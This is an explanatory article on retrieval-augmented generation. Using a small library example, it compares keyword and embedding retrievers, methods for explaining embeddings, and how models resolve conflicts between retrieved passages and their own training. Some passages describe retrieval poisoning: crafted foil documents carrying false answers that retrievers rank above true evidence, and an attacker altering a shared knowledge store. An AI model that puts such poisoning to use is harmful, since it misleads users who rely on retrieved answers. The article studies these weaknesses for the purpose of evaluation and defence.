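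Sharing a store makes the error easier to fix, because it takes one edit instead of about five, but harder to notice. With separate stores, comparing the services' answers would show five that differed from the other 95, whereas with one store all 100 would give the same wrong answer. An attacker who altered the shared entry would also reach every service. In practice, separate stores would catch fewer errors than in this example, because many copy from the same web pages and so are less independent than the example assumes.

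Shared stores are in tension with Drexler's 2019 proposal to have diverse systems check each other and to give different information to systems working on different problems. If a service that writes an answer and a service that checks it consult the same mistaken entry, the checker will probably approve the mistake. In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler partly resolves this tension by expecting many competing stores, some of them private, which he says "prevents single points of epistemic failure". But a correction to one store then no longer reaches the systems that use the others.

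Designers could give the services that write answers one shared store and give the checkers another, compiled from different sources. The library could then check an answer about loan periods against the minutes of the meeting that adopted the rule. Checking the answer against D1 again would only confirm that the service had copied D1 correctly.

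## Why a passage was retrieved: keyword search and learned embeddings compared

A correction to D1 helps a visitor only if the retriever finds D1. Inspecting that step means explaining why the retriever chose one passage over another, well enough to predict what it will return for a reworded question. A person can do this by hand for keyword search. Learned embeddings can find relevant passages that share no words with the question, but researchers are still working out how to explain their results.

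### The parts of a keyword score

BM25, the usual formula for lexical search, adds up a contribution from each word that the question and the passage share. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) gives the version in Lucene, a widely used open-source search library:

score(D, Q) = Σ_t IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k1 + 1) / (f(t, D) + k1 × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

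Here t is a word in the question, and f(t, D) is the number of times it occurs in document D. |D| is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average document length in the store. N is the number of documents, and n(t) is the number that contain the word, so IDF is high for rare words. The constant k1, commonly 1.2, limits how much repetition can add to the score, and b, commonly 0.75, sets how much the score is reduced for long documents.

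Search software often drops very common words and trims endings. The visitor's question, "How long can I keep a book?", then becomes "long", "keep" and "book". Only "book" occurs in the store, and only in D1. The calculation has four steps:

- Rarity: one document in three contains "book", so IDF = ln(1 + 2.5 / 1.5) = 0.98.
- Length: D1 has 10 words and the average is 8.33, so the length factor is 0.25 + 0.75 × 10 / 8.33 = 1.15.
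- Frequency: "book" occurs once, which gives 1 × 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × 1.15) = 0.92.
- Score: 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.91.

D2 and D3 score zero. A reader can also use each factor to see what would change the result. If D1 were of average length, it would score 0.98. If it mentioned books twice in the same number of words, it would score 1.28, well short of double its current score.

The staff can also use the formula to predict what other questions will return before anyone asks them. If a visitor asks "What is the loan period?", D2 scores 2.10 because only it contains the words "loan" and "period", while D1 scores zero. The visitor will therefore get only the outdated rule. The staff can also see how to fix this, by adding the words "loan period" to D1.

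An explanation of this kind has to name the exact formula, because BM25 is a family of formulas. *BM25S* (2024), a fast software implementation, reproduces five variants. In *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval*, Mori, Yih and colleagues (2025) used a version that leaves out the 1 inside the logarithm. With that version, D1 scores only 0.47, and any matching word that occurs in more than half of the documents lowers a document's score.

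### The single number from a dense retriever

A dense retriever turns the question and each passage into vectors and usually compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = Σ_i q_i d_i / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The formula multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds the products, and divides out the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

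Suppose vectors had only two coordinates. In this invented example, the question is (0.80, 0.60), D1 is (0.96, 0.28) and D2 is (0.60, 0.80). Each vector has length 1, so D1 scores 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.94 and D2, the outdated rule, ranks first with 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Each score is a sum of one part per coordinate, but the parts don't help the staff because nobody can say what either coordinate stands for. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of such coordinates. The staff also can't tell which word in D1 to change to raise its score.

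In return, the retriever can match "keep" to "loan", so D2 gets a high score although it shares no words with the question.

### Short, early, repeated and literal text

Researchers can still find out what affects a dense retriever's scores by changing one property of a document at a time. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents for 250 factual questions. In their main bias tests both documents contained the answer, so a retriever that responded only to the answer should have scored them about equally. The retrievers consistently gave higher scores to a document when:

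- it contained only the sentence with the answer, without the rest of the article;
- that sentence came at the beginning and not the end;
- other sentences repeated the name in the question;
- it spelled the name exactly as the question did.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these properties in a document that didn't contain the answer. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", this document repeated the game's title twice and said it received mixed reviews. The competing document named the publisher, Ubisoft, but had four unrelated sentences before the answer and the same four after it. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs.

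These pairs were artificial, with the answer deliberately buried in irrelevant text, so a retriever won't fail this often on an ordinary store. BM25 would probably choose many of the same foils, since its formula also gives higher scores to short documents, repeated words and exact matches. But the staff can see this in the formula and can switch off the length penalty by setting b to zero, while a dense retriever has no such setting.

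The researchers added a false answer to the foils and gave them to GPT-4o models to measure the effect on answers. The retrievers ranked these poisoned documents above the true evidence every time, and the models performed 34% worse than with no document. The newer models tested by Zhou and colleagues usually kept a correct answer when a passage contradicted it, so the damage may be smaller today for facts that a model already knows.

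Many RAG systems rewrite the question before searching, which might weaken these biases. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masking or Mitigating?* with five rewriting methods and six retrievers. Asking a language model to rephrase the question cut the average measure of bias by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02. But the measure was a t-statistic, the average difference between two scores divided by its standard error, so added noise alone can reduce it. For example, if one kind of document leads by 2 points on average with a standard error of 0.25, t is 8. If more noise doubles the standard error, t falls to 4 even though the average lead is still 2 points.

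Goyal and colleagues found signs that this had happened. After simple rewriting, scores correlated more strongly with the answer's position and with repetition. On the foils, the retriever Contriever stayed at 0.8%, and the best of the three retrievers they reported rose only from 2.0% to 3.6%. Searching with a hypothetical answer drafted by a model raised that best result to 20%. It reached 26% when they first trained the drafting model on the document they had built the test pair from, which a working system couldn't do without already knowing where the answer was.

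### Combinations that no question can retrieve

Better training might reduce these biases, but a retriever that represents each text as one vector also has a mathematical limit. Suppose each vector were a single number, and a document's score were its number multiplied by the question's. If the question's number is positive, the documents rank from the largest number to the smallest, and if it is negative, the order reverses. If D2's number lies between those of D1 and D3, the top two can be D1 and D2, or D2 and D3, but no rewording of the question can make them D1 and D3.

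More coordinates allow more combinations, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound on how many a system needs. Take n documents and require that, for every possible set of k of them, some question scores that whole set above all the rest by at least 2γ. Then the number of coordinates d must satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

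where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof gives each set its own question vector. If two sets differ, each contains a document that the other lacks, and the two questions must rank those documents in opposite orders by a clear margin. Their vectors therefore have to lie at least 2γ apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many vectors that far apart.

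With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, retrieving sets of 1,000 requires embeddings with at least 3,296 coordinates. According to Weller and colleagues, web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 coordinates. For sets of ten passages, which are more typical in RAG, the lower bound is only 52 coordinates, so the theorem alone places little limit on an ordinary service.

Their experiments suggest that the practical limit is tighter. They adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test, which no real retriever can do, and looked for the number of documents at which some pairs could no longer be retrieved together. Extending the fitted curve gives about 4 million documents for vectors with 1,024 coordinates and 250 million for 4,096. This is a long extrapolation from small experiments, but Meta AI's Sphere, with 906 million passages, is well past both figures.

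Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short documents about what invented people like. Each question, such as "Who likes apples?", has exactly two relevant documents. The embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the relevant documents in their first 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. In a smaller version with 46 documents, the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms, and BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below the scores of most of the embedding models.

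LIMIT is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. The directly adjusted vectors could handle the 46-document version with 12 coordinates, yet real models with far more still failed it, so something besides the number of coordinates must be causing the failures. The theorem also doesn't identify which combinations a given retriever will miss, so an auditor can't use it to list them.

### Explaining an embedding after the fact

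Several groups have answered that embeddings only look opaque, and that the right tool can break them into parts with meanings. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few items in a large dictionary of features:

x ≈ b + Σ_j c_j w_j

Here x is the embedding, b is a fixed vector, w_j is the direction of feature j and c_j is its strength. The network is limited to a few features per text, so nearly all the c_j are zero. A language model then reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "Salary trend reports".

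These labels help people predict rankings. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, showed people the labels and their strengths for a question and two passages, and asked which passage the retriever had ranked higher. People answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from common sense, since a good retriever usually ranks the passage whose labels fit the question better above the other. The labels also omit part of the embedding. Searching with vectors rebuilt from about 32 features per text gave only 80% of the original score on a standard ranking measure. Using 128 features raised this to 90%, but made the individual features harder to interpret.

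In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features affect the score. Their method estimates the embeddings that three texts about the document would have: a summary, a description of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers. It then lists the features that the question shares with the document or with any of these estimates. Removing the shared features' directions from the document's original embedding lowered its similarity to the question on all seven datasets, and by more than removing features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. Keeping only the shared features' directions raised the similarity. Removing the directions of features that the question didn't share also raised it, while keeping only those directions lowered it.

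This causal evidence is stronger than a plausible label, but it concerns the features as a group, and individual labels can still mislead. In one example, a question about Karl Marx's account of profit matched a passage on surplus value through three features. Two of them, including "Surplus value and capitalist profit", were inactive in the document's original embedding and appeared only in the estimates. The two labels describe the passage well, but they are weaker evidence of why it ranked where it did, because the retriever computed its score from the original embedding.

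In *IMRNNs*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026) add small networks that adjust the embeddings for each question, then find the words closest in meaning to the adjustment. For one relevant document, the words included "Peso" and "Mexico". This method explains the change made by the added networks but not the starting score. The researchers checked the explanations only by examining selected questions.

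An explanation of a ranking must also be precise enough to distinguish passages with similar scores. In the two-coordinate example, D2 scored 0.96 and D1 scored 0.94. If an explanation reproduces each score only to within 0.05, it could include sensible features for both documents without establishing which ranks higher. Explanations of embeddings are therefore useful for learning what kinds of content affect a retriever's scores and finding features that push those scores in the wrong direction, but so far they only partly explain why one passage ranked above another.

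### Designs between words and vectors

Another option is to build a retriever whose score consists of readable parts. SPLADE, a neural retriever, gives each text a weight for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, including words the text doesn't contain. To score document d for query q, it multiplies their weights for each entry j and adds up the products, Σ_j w_j(q) w_j(d). It might add "borrow" to the visitor's question, and a reader could see that this word led to D1 being retrieved. The reader still couldn't see why the network added the word or gave it that weight.

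ColBERT keeps a separate vector for each token. For every token in the question, it finds the most similar token in the passage, then adds up these similarities. A reader might see that the best match for "keep" was "borrowed", though their similarity is again a single number from a neural network. The score is readable but can still be biased. ColBERTv2, one of the eight retrievers in the foil test, chose the document with the answer in only 7.6% of pairs.

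In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) search with the same features that explain the results. They train a sparse autoencoder on the token vectors of an existing dense retriever, treat each feature as a word, and rank documents with BM25. The score has the same exact breakdown as in the library example, with features in place of words. One feature covers "buy", "bought" and "purchase", so the method can match some synonyms. About a third of the features track particular words and a tenth track narrow concepts, but most cover a broad topic such as archaeology, which gives a reader only a rough reason for a match.

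Clavié and colleagues ran several designs on LIMIT. The last column shows what share of the right documents appeared in the first 20 results.

| Retriever | The score is a sum over | Still unexplained | Found in first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | shared words | nothing in the score itself | 95% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, a ColBERT model | best match for each question token | why two tokens are similar | 86% |
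| SPLADE-v3 | weighted words | why a word has its weight | 67% |
| Latent Terms with Contriever | shared features | what a feature covers | 51% |
| Contriever, a dense retriever | coordinates | what any coordinate means | 3% |

LIMIT suits BM25 unusually well because its questions and documents use the same words. The comparison between the last two rows is more interesting because both start from the same neural network. Contriever had learned much of what it needed to find the right documents, but comparing one vector per text did not use it.

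### The price in accuracy

Keyword search has readable scores, so there is little reason to give it up for embeddings unless they find more. Researchers often compare the two with nDCG@10, which gives credit for each relevant item in the first ten results, with less credit for lower positions. An item at position i earns 1 / log2(i + 1), and dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score from 0 to 1. If only one document is relevant, ranking it first scores 1, second 0.63, and tenth 0.29.

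On BEIR, a collection of 15 varied search datasets, Clavié and colleagues report an average score of 0.419 for BM25. Contriever scores about the same, at 0.415, but the newer dense retriever Nomic reaches 0.521 and GTE-ModernColBERT 0.547. SPLADE-v3, at 0.502, closes most of the gap between BM25 and Nomic, and its relevance scores are still sums of contributions from individual words.

Some of the reported gaps come from how researchers run the comparison. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in code search, where the retriever was given a description of a change to a program and had to find the source files that the change had edited. On 472 curated descriptions, the main dense retriever led BM25 by 0.121 when both searched chunks of 1,000 characters. Dense retrievers need short chunks because they cut off long inputs, but BM25 works better on whole files.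 When BM25 indexed whole files, the lead fell to 0.034, too small to distinguish from zero. Counting edited test files as relevant too raised it to 0.165.

On unedited descriptions from programmers, the dense retriever kept a lead of 0.059 to 0.125. It did best, on average, where a description lacked the rare words that appear in the code. Xue and colleagues therefore had a language model suggest likely function names, file names and error terms for each description, and added these to the BM25 query. They call this generate-then-grep, after the text-search tool grep. With the added terms, BM25 led by 0.081 on the curated descriptions and by 0.054 to 0.062 on the unedited ones, though the smaller margins could be due to chance. The added terms helped the dense retriever much less.

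The comparison slightly favours BM25, because Xue and colleagues tuned it on the same queries they used to test it. The language model may also have been trained on the code. Memorization of the changes doesn't fully explain the result, because the method still won on changes made after the model's release. But the model might have less relevant training for an organization's private files.

In generate-then-grep, a model adds words to the query before the keyword search, so the ranking stays readable. For the visitor's question, the model might add "borrow", "loan", "period" and "days". D1 would then score 2.25 and D2 2.60, so BM25 would return both documents, with the outdated D2 first because it is shorter. The staff can trace this result to particular words if the log keeps the expanded query. They can't fully explain why the model chose those words, but they can read and remove them.

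Code is full of distinctive names, so it suits keyword search better than most text. Results for legal text are mixed. Mori and colleagues searched paragraphs from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which often repeats earlier wording. BM25 beat every off-the-shelf dense model on four of seven measures, but a dense model trained further on the court's own citations beat BM25 on all seven. An organization with plenty of training examples from its own field may therefore lose more accuracy by choosing keyword search for its readability than one that would otherwise use a general-purpose embedding model.

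Many systems avoid the choice by combining both rankings. In the code study, combining them by position raised nDCG@10 from 0.550 for the dense retriever alone to 0.609, and the combination also performed better on a held-out set of 539 queries. A reader can see which retriever put a file near the top of the combined list, but has a full explanation only for BM25's contribution. None of the classifiers or language models that Xue and colleagues tried could predict which retriever would do better on a given query.

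### Passages that never appear

Even a readable score covers only the passages that the search returned. For "What is the loan period?", a log with BM25 scores would show D2 at 2.10 and fully explain that number, but it would not show that D1 exists. The staff would notice the omission with three documents, but with millions they would have to suspect that something was missing and search for it with other words.

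BM25 at least narrows down the reasons for an omission. Either the passage lacks the query's words, or other passages scored higher on factors that anyone can compare. A dense retriever may have ranked the missing passage eleventh by a tiny margin or nowhere near the top, and a reader can't tell why from the log in either case. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes "hidden documents" that can't rank first for any question. D2 was one of these in the earlier example with single numbers, because the document in the middle never has the highest score. Cosine similarity avoids this because a question vector pointing in exactly the same direction as a passage's vector would rank that passage first, but there may be no real question that produces such a vector.

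A neural reranker can also undo the benefit of a readable first search, because the BM25 score then explains why a passage was among the candidates but not why it reached the generator. Such models can be very accurate, but their choices don't break down into factors as a BM25 score does. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, completely solved the 46-document version of LIMIT when Weller and colleagues gave it all the documents at once.

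A user can look for omissions by running a second retriever of a different kind and reading what only one of them found. In the code study, most of the dense retriever's remaining lead came from finding more of the right files in its first ten results, so the files that only it returned would have been a good place to look for what BM25 had missed. This comparison won't reveal a document that both retrievers miss, and no one will find it unless they already know to look for it.

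## Whether the model answers from the passages or from its own memory

Even when the retriever finds D1, the generator may answer "14 days" from its training. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) defines a knowledge conflict as a disagreement between a passage and what the model learned in training.

### How parametric knowledge enters an answer

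Parametric knowledge can enter an answer in at least four ways, and some are much easier to spot in a retrieval log than others.

- Overriding a passage: the context contains only D1, but the service answers "14 days". The log exposes this because the answer contradicts the text.
- Filling a gap: the retriever returns only D3, the opening hours, and the service answers "14 days" anyway. A reader can see that no passage supports the answer.
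- Interpreting a term: D1 doesn't say whether days when the library is closed count towards the 21. If the service says that a book borrowed on 1 March is due on 22 March, it has settled that question from what it learned about other libraries.
- Choosing among passages: D1 and D2 are both in the context, and the generator follows D2 because it matches what it learned. The answer "14 days (D2)" has a real source that supports it.

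The last of these is the hardest to notice. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models given contradictory passages preferred the one that agreed with their training. A model with outdated parametric knowledge can therefore cite an outdated document left in the store to support its answer.

### Early tests with altered passages

Longpre and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and asked again. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". They summarized this behaviour with a memorization ratio:

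M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions that still get the original answer, and p_s is the share that get the substituted one. If 20 of 100 altered questions get the original answer and 50 get the substitute, M is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 0.29.

The generator was T5, trained on questions and answers. When trained on Natural Questions, it gave the original answer instead of the one in the altered passage up to 20% of the time. When trained on news questions, it did so up to 75% of the time. This happened most often with questions from the training data, and more often in larger models. Adding altered passages to the training data made the problem negligible, so how much a model relies on its memory depends on how developers train it.

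Three years later, accepting false passages was a more common failure than ignoring correct ones. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, using documents with altered answers. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o gave the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time.

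Models were less likely to accept an altered answer the further it was from their own. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg. With a document that gave the correct dose, 30 mg, it answered correctly. It also accepted 45 mg from an altered document, but returned to 20 mg when the altered dose was 3, 12 or 300 mg. This tendency helps against gross misprints, but a model may also reject a true statement that looks odd. If the library raised its limit to 300 days, the model might treat the new rule as a mistake.

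### Instructions to use only the passages

Many RAG prompts instruct the generator to answer only from the passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) examined how strictly one small model followed this instruction. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to run on a machine with 8 GB of memory. The prompt told it to reply "Not enough information" when the context was insufficient. The test used 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects, repeated for a total of 147 runs in each condition.

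| Context | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |
| No passages, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model never answered from memory, although the last row shows that it could have answered most of the questions that way. It was also about six points more accurate with no passages than with retrieved ones. It lost accuracy mainly on questions where the retriever had missed the relevant text. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

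Fasolino cautions that the six-point difference doesn't come from a matched comparison, because the model needed a different instruction when it had no passages. The 147 refusals come from only 37 questions and one compressed model, so other models may behave differently.

Fasolino concludes that under this instruction the context replaces parametric knowledge instead of competing with it. The refusals suggest that the model doesn't fill gaps from memory, but they don't show whether training affects how it interprets a relevant passage or chooses between two. Refusals are still useful for inspection because staff can see that either the store lacks something or the retriever missed it. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues hid such gaps when it answered correctly even though no retrieved passage contained the answer, as it sometimes did.

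Larger models respond just as strongly to instructions. Jeripity Venkata gave five models questions, each with one sentence stating a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. In the second column, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. The last column covers a smaller set of 100 questions, where the model was told to use its own knowledge and not the document.

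| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it 100% of the time. Many of the questions were obscure, and Claude answered only 52% correctly on its own, so in about half the cases the sentence didn't displace a correct answer. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed the sentence 98.7% of the time on the most popular third of the subjects. Jeripity Venkata calls such models "correctable but vulnerable", since their readiness to follow a document leads them to accept both corrections and errors.

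These rates are much higher than those of Zhou and colleagues, and the design of the tests probably explains part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used only questions the model could answer, and the rest of each altered passage might still point to the original answer, whereas a single false sentence contains no such clues. Jeripity Venkata explains an older disagreement in the same way, arguing that models are less likely to follow a passage with a swapped name than one written from the start to support the false answer. If so, a librarian updating a rule will probably have more success rewriting the whole document than changing a single number and leaving traces of the old rule.

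Wording and unrelated text can also affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often. Replacing the question with an opening for the model to complete, "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed the share of remembered answers by as much as 95 percentage points in one model. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in one model and lowered it by up to 39 points in others.

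These prompts are simpler than those of a real RAG service, and the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. Still, the results are a reason to test a service with many wordings of the same question. A library service that follows D1 when a visitor asks "How long can I keep a book?" may still agree with a visitor who asks "I have two weeks, right?"

### Amplifying the effect of a passage

Developers can also favour the passages by changing how the model picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model both with and without the passages and exaggerates the difference. It works on logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

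adjusted score = (1 + α) × logit(with context) − α × logit(without context)

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the library's generator is choosing between "21" and "14", with these invented scores:

| | Score for "21" | Score for "14" | Probability of "21" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without D1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| With D1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 2 × 2.0 − 0 = 4.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 2.0 = 1.0 | 0.95 |

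Without D1, "21" is 2.0 points behind "14", and with D1 it is 0.5 ahead, a shift of 2.5 points. With α = 1, the method adds that shift again, which puts "21" ahead by 3.0 and raises its probability from 0.62 to 0.95.

With α = 1, the setting Shi and colleagues used for knowledge conflicts, the share of answers that matched the altered passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. It rose only from 73.0% to 77.1% for an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, because that model already followed most passages.

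The formula doesn't account for whether the passage is true. Suppose the generator had learned the new rule, but the retriever returned only the outdated D2. The scores might be 3.0 for "21" and 0 for "14" without D2, and 2.0 for "21" and 1.5 for "14" with it. Ordinary decoding with D2 would still favour the correct answer, "21". The formula changes the scores to 1.0 for "21" and 3.0 for "14", which raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.38 to 0.88.

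A later method, AdaCAD, automatically sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's two probability distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the example with D1, α would be about 0.21. The divergence is symmetric, so exchanging the two distributions doesn't change it. It measures how much the passage and the model's training disagree, but not which is right.

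### Testing the same question with right and wrong contexts

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) examines this weakness with GRACE, a test that keeps the question fixed and changes only the context, so any change in the answers must come from the context. Each context is a set of linked facts from Wikidata and has four versions. The first has the correct facts, the second omits the fact that leads to the answer, the third replaces that fact with a false one, and the fourth includes both the true and the false fact.

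The most informative cases are the 267 questions where Llama 3.1 8B was given a wrong context but could answer correctly without one. With ordinary decoding, the model answered 19.9% of them wrongly. Context-aware decoding and AdaCAD, which amplify the context's influence, raised this to 47.9% and 69.7% respectively. Each of the three methods answered only 11% to 13% correctly. With ordinary decoding, then, the model avoided most errors by declining to answer and seldom answered from memory. Amplifying the context turned many of those refusals into wrong answers.

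With wrong contexts, AdaCAD's average weight was nearly the same on questions that the model could answer unaided (0.375) as on the others (0.367). When the contexts were right, AdaCAD scored highest of any method, with 66.8 against 55.7 for the plain reader. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Pham Van and Tran conclude that no fixed rule can suit every store. If π is the share of contexts that are right, a fixed rule's average score on questions where the context gives an answer is

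score = π × (score with right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong contexts)

The plain reader scored 55.7 with right contexts and −19.1 with wrong ones. It would average about 48 if 90% of contexts were right, but slightly below zero if only 25% were. A better decision needs an estimate of π, the share of right contexts, for the store in use, and evidence about whether the model is right on the question at hand.

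Their own system has the model write down what it knows as separate notes, then estimates how reliable each note is and lets the operator set π. With Llama, it averaged 35.0 across all four versions of the context, against 27.5 for the best alternative. With a larger Qwen model, it averaged 45.3, against 29.4. On a housing law test, where the model alone got 60% of the questions wrong, the Qwen version scored 2.0, against 11.4 for the plain reader. A model's memory can improve on the store only in subjects the model knows well, which are unlikely to include local lending rules.

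### Signs of the two sources inside the model

Researchers with access to the weights can look inside the generator for signs of both the passages and the model's memory. A language model passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads in these layers bring in information from earlier text, including the passages. The layers also contain feed-forward networks, which seem to supply much of what the model learned in training.

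*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses this division of labour to detect answers that depart from accurate passages. It calculates a similarity score, which measures how similar each new token is to the parts of the passages that an attention head focuses on. It also measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next token. In Llama 2 7B, unfaithful answers had lower similarity scores for 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads, and the feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the predictions more.

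Sun and colleagues also found that disturbing the heads that copy text, or amplifying the later feed-forward networks, made truthful answers less probable than doing the same to other parts of the model. This is evidence that these parts matter, but not that the scores measure how much an answer depended on each source. Sun and colleagues call the scores proxies. *LUMINA* (2025) objects that such work shows a correlation with unfaithful answers without validating what the scores measure. According to *FACTUM* (2026), the second score also relies on an unreliable method of reading the middle layers.

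ReDeEP detected unfaithful answers with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.82 on its main dataset. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so the method misorders about a fifth to a quarter of such pairs. That is good enough to select answers for checking, but not to certify that a particular answer is faithful. The method also looks only for departures from accurate passages. *InterpDetect* (2025), a successor to ReDeEP, describes the opposite mistake, in which models tend to rely too much on the retrieved text even when their parametric knowledge could add to it.

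Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested more directly whether an internal signal affects which source a model uses. They gave small models the same false claim in two wordings, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident wording about 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time. They found a direction in the model's internal vectors that separated the two wordings, then swapped the two prompts' values along that direction, over several layers, without changing the rest of each vector.

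In three models, the exchange moved behaviour on each prompt an average of 15% to 34% of the way towards behaviour on the other, while exchanges along random directions did almost nothing. Adding the effects on both prompts gives 30% to 68%, where a complete exchange of behaviour would be 200%. The direction therefore affects the choice, but most of the effect of the wording remains unexplained.

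Shih and colleagues also found a direction that carried information the models barely used. When learned from questions about either states or countries, it distinguished confident from doubtful claims almost perfectly in the other set. Changing the models' activations along it at any one layer hardly affected which source they followed. A monitor using such a direction could correctly report that the model represented D1 as authoritative, even though this had little effect on the answer.

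### Obeying the store, correcting it or reporting the conflict

Developers have to decide what the generator should do when a passage contradicts its training. If the generator always follows the passages, it repeats any errors in them, but letting it correct them makes its answers depend again on knowledge that nobody can read or edit.

The case for answering from the passages is strongest when the operator maintains the store and is a better source on the subject than the model's memory. The library's staff know their own lending rules, and if the service gives a wrong answer, they can find and fix the faulty document. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this policy that learns how much each feed-forward network should contribute at every step. Training rewards answers that agree with the reference and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The method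 improved on competing methods by up to 3.49% on standard RAG tasks.

Having a model follow its retrieved passages works badly when anyone can write them. In May 2024, Google's AI summaries included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Pham Van and Tran point out that both answers accurately repeated retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. People could read the sources, but that didn't prevent the bad advice.

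Correcting the passage from memory would have helped there, and it could prevent serious harm when a passage misprints a drug dose. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models to do this. Several models debate the answers to questions paired with good and bad passages, and the generator learns from the record to use reliable passages and fall back on its own knowledge when they are misleading. This training requires the correct answers, which the generator doesn't have in use, and a new rule that contradicts its training can look just like an error.

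Silent correction also hides faults in the store. Suppose D2 is the only loan rule in the store, but the generator has learned the new rule and answers "21 days". The visitor gets the right answer, but the staff don't learn that D2 is out of date. They may find out only when the rule changes again and the generator's memory is out of date too.

A third policy is to report the conflict. The service could answer, "The library's rules allow 21 days (D1). This differs from the 14 days I would have given without them." The visitor gets an answer from the store, and the staff learn where the generator's training differs from it. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, which answers once with the documents and once without, compares the two answers, and follows the documents if the answers differ. In a check on 100 examples, the comparison was 81% accurate and caught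 77% of the conflicts.

The system also detects contradictions between documents and adds notes about them to the answer. Removing the notes lowered correctness by only 1.3 percentage points but lowered the average transparency rating from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A language model gave the ratings, and the scale favours answers with such notes, so this is weak evidence that the notes help people.

A system can show how it handles a conflict between a passage and its own memory and still decide wrongly. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the generator three visible signals: how closely the passage matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and whether the model seems able to answer on its own. In their tests, misleading passages then overrode correct knowledge less often. But when Pham Van and Tran ran the method on GRACE, it scored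 17.0, against 27.5 for the plain reader.

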